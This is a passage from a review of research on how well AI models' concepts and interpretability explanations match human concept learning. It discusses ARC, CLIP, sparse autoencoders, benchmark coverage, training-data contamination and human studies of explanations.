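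Tasks with the same operation may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs of tasks with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest control, the peak for operation fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. A comparison that used only visual features, without the model, reached 59.96%. Visual similarity therefore explains some of the grouping but probably not most of it.

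The concept figure is hard to interpret because half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "extend to boundary", are also operations. For those eight, grouping by concept and by operation gave similar results. For the other eight, such as "inside and outside", the peak for operation was about 76%, higher than the peak for concept. Some of the advantage for operation may also come from the labels, since tasks that share an operation may have more in common than tasks that share a broad concept.

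Mondorf and colleagues caution that their result is correlational. They did not change the model's activity to see whether it would carry out a different operation, so the model may not use this structure to solve the tasks. The structure also differs from the benchmark's concepts, but it may not differ from people's. If people had to sort the 1,600 tasks by similarity, they might also group many of them by operation.

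### Predicting people's choices as they learn

Researchers can also test a model's representation by how well it predicts what people do while they learn a new category. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had 91 people sort pictures of objects and animals as gifts for two dinosaurs with different tastes. Each person sorted 120 different pictures and learned after each choice whether it was right. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the picture was. In a second experiment, 82 people chose between two pictures on each of 60 trials, and the reward depended on the same kinds of property.

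The researchers then gave the same pictures to 86 networks. They kept each network fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on its numbers for the pictures a person had already seen. The classifier predicted the category of the next picture, and the researchers measured how well these predictions accounted for the person's choices:

fit = 1 − (the model's prediction error ÷ the error from random guessing).

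The error for each trial is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of one half, for a total error of about 83 over 120 trials. A model with a total error of 50 has a fit of about 0.40. The model has to predict people's mistakes as well as their correct answers, so a model that is always right does not fit best.

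Versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the first experiment and the top six in the second. In the first experiment, 16 of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than the properties the researchers had used to define the categories, which suggests that something besides those properties also influenced people.

CLIP was trained on captions, but also on more pictures than most of the other networks. Demircan and colleagues therefore compared networks of the same size trained on the same pictures, with and without captions. Training with captions still gave better predictions. Captions add information, though, so this comparison doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the training method or the text itself.

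Both experiments used properties derived from people's similarity judgements, and each rule depended on a single property. A network that predicts choices well in these experiments might do worse with an exclusive-or rule like Type II. The linear classifier did the learning, so the results are about what is easy to learn from a network's representations, not how the network itself learns.

Three of the tested methods were designed to make networks more human-like, but none consistently improved predictions of people's choices. The more a network relied on the same parts of a picture as people did, the worse it tended to predict those choices (ρ = −0.48). A network can therefore become more human-like by one measure without doing so by another.

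### Changing a model's hierarchy

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue that image models often represent fine distinctions well but broad categories poorly. For example, a standard network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

To measure this, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new set of human odd-one-out judgements. Coarse questions use three pictures from broadly different categories, and fine questions use three from the same category. Boundary questions test whether people and models draw the line between categories in the same place.

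The researchers also developed a way to train models on human similarity judgements. They had too few judgements to retrain large models directly, so they first adjusted one large model, the teacher, to predict those judgements. Its predictions were right 61.7% of the time, and even a perfect model would reach only about 67% because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used the teacher to label a large number of new sets of three pictures, and trained other models to match those labels. The table gives the range of accuracy across models before and after this training, compared with one third for guessing.

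| Question | Before (%) | After (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Fine | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Boundary | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Some models scored higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other. This is possible because the majority choice is treated as the correct answer, and individuals often disagree with it. Their higher scores do not mean that the models understood the categories better than people did.

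The training also changed how the models organised pictures. Pictures from the same everyday category, such as dogs, tended to move closer together. Those from the same broad category, such as animals, moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad categories moved apart. The lizards ended up near other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. Its correlation (ρ) with how long people took to answer the coarse questions rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training to about 0.5 afterwards.

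This shows that a human-like hierarchy can be taught, but it did not emerge unprompted. The researchers favoured a hierarchy from the start by choosing sets of three pictures in which two were usually more closely related than the third. With the new structure, the models also got better at classifying pictures from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. It is less certain whether the structure would improve predictions of how people learn categories. Three methods gave no consistent improvement in Demircan and colleagues' experiments, and Lukas Muttenthaler had worked on one of them.

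### What sparse autoencoders do to the structure

All the results so far are about the models' own activity. An explanation method adds a step between the model and the reader, so an unfamiliar structure in an explanation could come from either the model or the method.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated Shani and colleagues' tests using the features of sparse autoencoders. For each word, they listed which features were active, ignoring how strongly. They measured the similarity of two words with the overlap formula Network Dissection uses, but counted features instead of pixels.

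The features recovered human category boundaries no better than the model's original activity did, and often slightly worse. For most categories, the features' correlation with human typicality was close to zero. Their rankings agreed more closely with rankings based on the original activity than with people's.

The autoencoder therefore can't fully explain the poor match with typicality, since the original activity did not match it well either. But listing only which features are active may also have lost information about typicality. If a "bird" feature were strongly active for a robin and weakly active for a penguin, its strength would reflect typicality, but the list would show only that it was active for both.

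Bolik and colleagues also tested what happens when a description becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the features for "shovel" to stay active and some features for "yellow" to join them. They wrote 200 sequences, each adding as many as five adjectives to a noun, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features switched off, and more switched off as they added adjectives.

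In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's processing of the phrase. Most of these were just below the level needed to count as active on the noun, rather than strongly suppressed. The model may therefore have kept much of the information that was missing from the list of active features. In simulations where the researchers knew the true features and simply added them together, wide enough autoencoders mostly kept the expected ones, so real models are apparently more complex than these simulations.

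The researchers did not ask people how much an adjective changes a concept. People don't always simply add the adjective's properties to the noun's, since a stone lion has few of the properties of a lion. But it is hard to believe that a yellow shovel lacks much of what makes something a shovel. Someone who reads the active features as a list of an object's properties could easily be misled.

Other autoencoders aim to produce a hierarchy of features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types on the activity of three image models. For all but one type, whose hierarchy is built in, they made one feature the parent of another if it was usually active whenever the other was. They then tested several properties that a good hierarchy should have. For the parent "tennis" and the child "tennis racket", these include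 the following:

| Property | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | The pictures that activate "tennis" are more varied than those that activate "tennis racket" |
| Implication | If "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" is active too |
| Refinement | If "tennis" is active, at least one of its children usually is |
| Correlation | Stronger activity in the children goes with stronger activity in "tennis" |

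To measure implication, for example, the researchers calculated how often the parent was active when the child was. If the child, "tennis racket", is active in 200 pictures and the parent, "tennis", is active in 180 of those, the score is 0.9.

Even a standard autoencoder's features formed sensible groups, but most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception came from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the activity with several different numbers of active features. With CLIP, 1,147 of the 3,341 features in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 of 2,120 for the standard autoencoder. In the autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy, parent and child features were active together as intended, but the children were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

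A common problem was absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. In its known form, the "tennis" feature switches off when "tennis racket" switches on. Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. People normally treat a clearer view of a tennis racket as stronger evidence of tennis.

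The results were similar for all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problems mainly to how the autoencoders are trained. The models' own concepts may have a better hierarchy than the features showed. Sparsity is a likely cause, because an autoencoder that has to use few features can use one fewer by leaving out "tennis" whenever "tennis racket" implies it.

The scores are based on the similarity between pictures, as measured by the image models, so they do not measure agreement with people, although the researchers checked some of them against a standard hierarchy of picture categories. A hierarchy can depart from ordinary categories. For example, one "birds" feature had sensible children for different kinds of bird, and its "chicken" feature had children for roosters, hens and eggs, but angels were also grouped under birds, probably because of their wings.

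Another feature, "pool", grouped swimming pools and fishing ponds with billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training on captions, where one word covers things that look nothing alike. If they are right, the odd category probably belongs to the model, and the autoencoder shows it accurately. Similar oddities can also come from the method used to study a model. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, found that searching a language model's features for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News. Their tool searches descriptions of the features written by another language model, so the match may reflect the wording of those descriptions more than how the first model represents foxes.

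## What do the existing benchmarks leave out?

To check whether an explanation uses a concept as people do, researchers need a record of how people learn and apply that concept, and a way to score explanations. Few benchmarks offer both. The table compares the main suites with two other datasets, CUB and answers from the number game. Researchers often test explanations on CUB, a set of labelled bird photographs. In the number game, people see a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judge which others fit the same concept. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a public set of these answers. A dash in the table is not a claim either way.

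| Dataset | Public data on people learning | Graded membership | Ambiguity | Natural images | Change over time | Abstract or social concepts | Test of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | – | No | Removed | No | No | Number, comparison | Heatmaps |
| CLEVRER | – | No | – | No | Yes | Cause | – |
| CLEVRER-Humans | – | Ratings from 1 to 5 | – | No | Yes | Cause | – |
| Kandinsky Patterns | – | No | – | No | No | Number, grouping | Concept labels |
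| CURI | – | No | Deliberate | No | – | Number, logic | – |
| Bongard-LOGO | – | No | Context decides | No | No | Geometry | – |
| ARC | Solution attempts | No | Accidental | No | Only in its third version | Number, geometry | Rules written as programs |
| ConceptARC | Accuracy | No | Accidental | No | No | Number, order, sameness | Models' stated rules |
| Number game | Yes | Share of people answering "yes" | Yes | No | No | Arithmetic | – |
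| CUB | – | In a relabelled version | – | Yes | No | No | Several |

ARC and ConceptARC come closest to having both. For ARC, Mondorf and colleagues point to H-ARC, which collects solution attempts by about 1,700 people.

### Mostly shapes and positions

Holzinger and colleagues reviewed nineteen datasets in 2023. At least twelve are CLEVR or extensions of it, three use video, and only one, V-PROM, uses real photographs. No suite in the table tests a social concept such as "promise" or "rude".

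ARC deliberately leaves out social concepts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that its tasks need no language or specialised knowledge, so a solver can't succeed just by knowing more facts. But explanations of language models often use social concepts, such as seniority and gender in LIBERTy's nurse interviews. A model's success with cubes and coloured grids is poor evidence that it has the human concept of seniority.

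Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) call the use cases for concept-based methods "limited, very narrow" in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 27 open problems. They also object that these methods assume someone already knows which concepts matter for the task. Explanations built on that assumption may fail on inputs unlike the training data. The manifesto cites CLEVR, Kandinsky Patterns and CLOSURE as signs of a need for explanations that use concepts and their positions, although those datasets are narrow too.

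These benchmarks are deliberately simple because simplicity gives designers control. Müller and Holzinger describe their figures as simple and therefore controllable. In photographs of kitchens, "fridge", "white" and "indoors" tend to appear together, whereas a generator can produce any of these properties without the others. The generator also records the true concepts, which is how rsbench could reveal models that gave correct answers based on the wrong concepts.

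This is a good reason to keep synthetic images, but not a reason to rely only on the designer's answers, since people can judge computer-drawn scenes just as they can judge photographs.

### One answer for each case

CLEVRER uses a fixed rule to decide which event is responsible for another. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *CLEVRER-Humans*, asked people instead. For 100 of CLEVRER's videos, online workers first completed sentences such as "___ because the yellow cylinder collides with the purple square". This gave 1,724 event descriptions, many of kinds that CLEVRER lacks, such as one object pushing another or changing direction. Networks trained on these descriptions then generated more for other videos. Workers removed the wrong ones and rated how responsible one event was for another, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The dataset has 23,032 annotations of event pairs from 1,099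 videos.

The researchers compared people's judgements with CLEVRER's rule on a sample of 50 videos. They applied the rule by labelling an earlier event as a cause of a later one if both involved the same object. The rule identified 96% of the pairs of events that people considered causal, but people agreed with only 62% of the pairs it labelled as causal. In one video, the rule labels a metal sphere as the cause of a rubber sphere leaving the scene, although the rubber sphere would have left anyway.

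A second rule used simulation to work out what would happen without the first event's objects. It found only 54% of the pairs that people considered causal, so a more sophisticated rule does not necessarily match human judgments better. Mao and colleagues suggest that the wording may have mattered, because they asked people what was "responsible" rather than what was the "cause". The exact percentages are doubtful, because no single set of event pairs could produce all six in the published comparison.

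The final test also discards most of the gradation in people's ratings. Mao and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and above as "yes", so "quite responsible" and "extremely responsible" became the same answer. People judged 84.5% of the answer options correctly, and the best model at the time judged 54% correctly. Always answering "no" would score about 51%. The same model had scored 98.5% on CLEVRER's own questions. Different ideas of causation may explain part of the drop, but the new questions also used many words that were not in the model's training data.

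Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem with their labels. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, note that researchers usually assume that a person who corrects a model's concepts is always certain and right. They collected CUB-S, a new set of labels for CUB in which people could express uncertainty about each attribute. In tests with simulated uncertainty, models trained only on definite labels handled uncertain corrections poorly. Training on uncertain labels helped, though too much uncertainty made the models worse.

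Uncertainty is not quite the same as graded membership. Someone might give "grey leg" a 50% chance because a branch hides the leg, or because the leg's colour is between grey and brown. Only the second case shows that the concept itself has a blurred boundary.

Other datasets record how people's answers vary for natural images. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) uses three public ones, including one that records how uncertain people were when classifying photographs into ten categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 64 people sorted images, each generated from two categories, and marked every choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. These datasets could help locate the boundaries of human concepts, but the participants already knew the categories, so their answers don't show how they learned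 them.

The number game does record what people infer from new examples. At least nine people judged each number from 1 to 100 for each set of examples, but the dataset gives only the share who said "yes". A share of 50% could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the people had one clear concept in mind and half had another.

### Telling rival concepts apart

Suppose a model sorts 100 photographs of household objects into two groups. According to an explanation, it uses the concept "furniture", but it really uses "large and standing on the floor". Sorting by either concept gives the same result for 90 of the photographs, which show things like wardrobes and spoons, but not for the other ten, which include a fridge and a wall shelf.

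Someone who uses the explanation to predict the model's answers will be right on 90 of the 100 photographs, even though it names the wrong concept. They will be wrong on the ten where the two concepts differ. With an explanation that names the right concept, they would be right on all 100, so only those ten photographs show which explanation is better.

A separate question is whether the model's concept matches the human one. Testing this requires people's answers. Suppose everyone agrees about the 90 photographs, but on each of the other ten, 70% of people give the answer that fits the designer's definition of "furniture" and 30% give the opposite. The table shows how often each concept would agree with a randomly chosen person.

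| Concept | All 100 photographs | The ten where the concepts differ |
|---|---|---|
| "Furniture" | 97% | 70% |
| "Large and standing on the floor" | 93% | 30% |

People disagree about the ten photographs, so no fixed set of answers could score above 70% on them. One concept matches the majority's answers on all ten and the other on none, yet their overall scores are almost the same, at 97% and 93%.

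The test also needs several people. If all the answers are independent, one person's ten answers will favour the wrong concept or produce a tie about 15% of the time. With three people's answers combined, this falls to about 2%.

Most suites don't provide the data for this calculation. In Kandinsky Patterns, for example, Müller and Holzinger have an "infallible authority" decide whether a figure belongs. But their definitions identify exactly the figures on which two hypotheses disagree, so a designer could generate as many as the test needs and ask people about them.

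### Fixed examples and similar participants

In most benchmark suites, the designer chooses the examples. People learning a concept can often choose their own, as when a child asks whether a bat is a bird. Some questions are more informative than others. If "even numbers" and "numbers below 10" both fit 2, 4 and 6, asking about 8 won't help because both concepts include it, but asking about 7 or 20 would tell them apart.

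A benchmark that supplies all the examples can't test whether a learner chooses examples as people do. Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, compared two ways for a program to choose which number to ask about in the number game. One picks the number expected to reduce uncertainty most. The other, which is closer to what people do, picks a number that should fit the rule if the program's best guess is right. The first method worked better for rules with several parts or exceptions, while the second learned simple rules faster.

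There are some exceptions. In their 2021 paper on Kandinsky Patterns, Holzinger and colleagues describe a system that learned CLEVR by asking its own questions and needed less training data as a result. ARC-AGI-3 replaces ARC's fixed examples with interactive environments that the solver has to explore. Chollet and colleagues designed its scoring to compare how many actions people and AI systems need.

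Few studies vary the age, culture or expertise of their participants. Qiu and Leong tested young children, but all 24 lived in the United States. The 64 people who sorted the images generated from two categories also had to live there and speak English as their first language. The "experts" in Bongard-LOGO had only read the instructions carefully. An experienced birdwatcher and a beginner may apply "striped wing" to different birds, and a single set of labels would not show that difference.

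Chollet and colleagues write that the basic knowledge ARC requires is common to all humans. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version, between two and ten people tried each task, and at least two had to solve it. This shows that people can solve the tasks without training, but not whether people of different ages or cultures would find the same rules natural.

### Tasks that models may have seen

People who take part in ARC studies have usually never seen the puzzles, but a model may have been trained on them. When Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, its written reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. They conclude that the model's training data probably contained a good deal of ARC material.

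Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a model can still benefit from training on many similar public tasks. Chollet and colleagues believe this is now happening with the first two versions of ARC, though they can't say how much it raises scores or whether developers intended it. This matters for concept learning because a model that has practised on hundreds of similar puzzles isn't really learning a concept from three examples.

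New tasks reduce the risk that models have already trained on the test, but only for a while. Mondorf and colleagues made ConceptARC-100 partly because the original ConceptARC had been public since 2023. They have published the new tasks too, so future models may train on them. A generator can keep producing new puzzles, but if they come from the same few templates, models can learn the templates.

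### One rule, five uses

A learner who has understood a rule should be able to do more than apply it to one new case. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, test five other uses of the rule behind each ARC puzzle. The model sees the usual examples and then, in separate conversations, has to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
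- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work out a possible starting grid from a finished one.

They tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC puzzles. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the standard way, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5. On P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the puzzles. Most of these models now have successors, which may do better.

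The drop is partly due to the scoring, which counts a mistake on any of the five tests as a failure. To allow for this, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%. Varying the uses therefore exposed more failures, but on these puzzles repetition alone revealed most of the unreliability.

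The models were especially bad at rejecting people's mistakes. On P-ARC, they accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong pairs people had made. People may have made some of these mistakes by applying a rule similar to the correct one. Those mistakes would be like the ten photographs on which two concepts disagree, where a learner most needs the right concept.

Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs. When the program was right but the answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only about 21% of the time. That percentage is less revealing than it seems, because a wrong answer must conflict with a fully correct program. The frequency of such mistakes would be a better measure.

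PotARCin still relies on one intended rule for each puzzle. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that a pair marked as wrong may fit another rule that also explains the examples. They also did not run a formal study with people. Many people who understand a puzzle couldn't write a program for it, so a human score on all five tests might be low for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Learning from an explanation

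Researchers who build concept-learning benchmarks mostly record whether the learner's answers are right. Those who test explanations compare them with existing labels or with the model's behaviour, and seldom study how people acquire the concepts. Even studies that show explanations to people are fairly rare in some areas. Longo and colleagues cite a survey of 127 works on counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different answer. Only 36 of those works included an evaluation with people.

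Some projects do connect the two. CLEVR-X, another extension of CLEVR, adds a written explanation to each answer. According to Holzinger and colleagues, participants in a user study found these explanations complete and well matched to the questions and pictures. But the explanations come from the program behind each question, so they describe that program's steps, which may differ from the steps a model took to reach its answer.

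In *Two4Two* (2021), people had to learn what a model was doing. The researchers made synthetic images with built-in biases that a model would use but people would find hard to notice. Thirty participants studied a grid of images with the model's outputs, then rated how plausible six hypotheses about its reasoning were. This is a concept-learning experiment in which people learn the model's concept. It gives researchers a baseline for testing explanations, which are useful only if people learn more from them than from the examples alone.

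Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, made this comparison directly. They taught people how to find a fault in an electric circuit with as few tests as possible. One group learned from examples alone, another also received explanations written by language models, and a third received short explanations written by experts. The benefit of an explanation is

benefit = (average score after studying the explanation) − (average score after learning alone).

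The score depends on how much information a person's chosen test would provide. If the fault could be in any of eight places, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides one bit of information, the maximum. A test that separates one place from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits. Participants also had to use the strategy on two new kinds of problem, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

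Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above simple templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies. In the experiment, however, people learned no better with the machine-written explanations than they did alone. The experts' short explanations helped those who had started with higher scores. Ai and colleagues call the results exploratory and suggest that an explanation can be too complicated for the task it is meant to simplify.

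They taught a strategy rather than a category, but a similar experiment would work for the household objects. One group could study the model's answers while another studied its explanation. Both groups could then predict how the model would sort the fridge, the wall shelf and the other eight disputed photographs.
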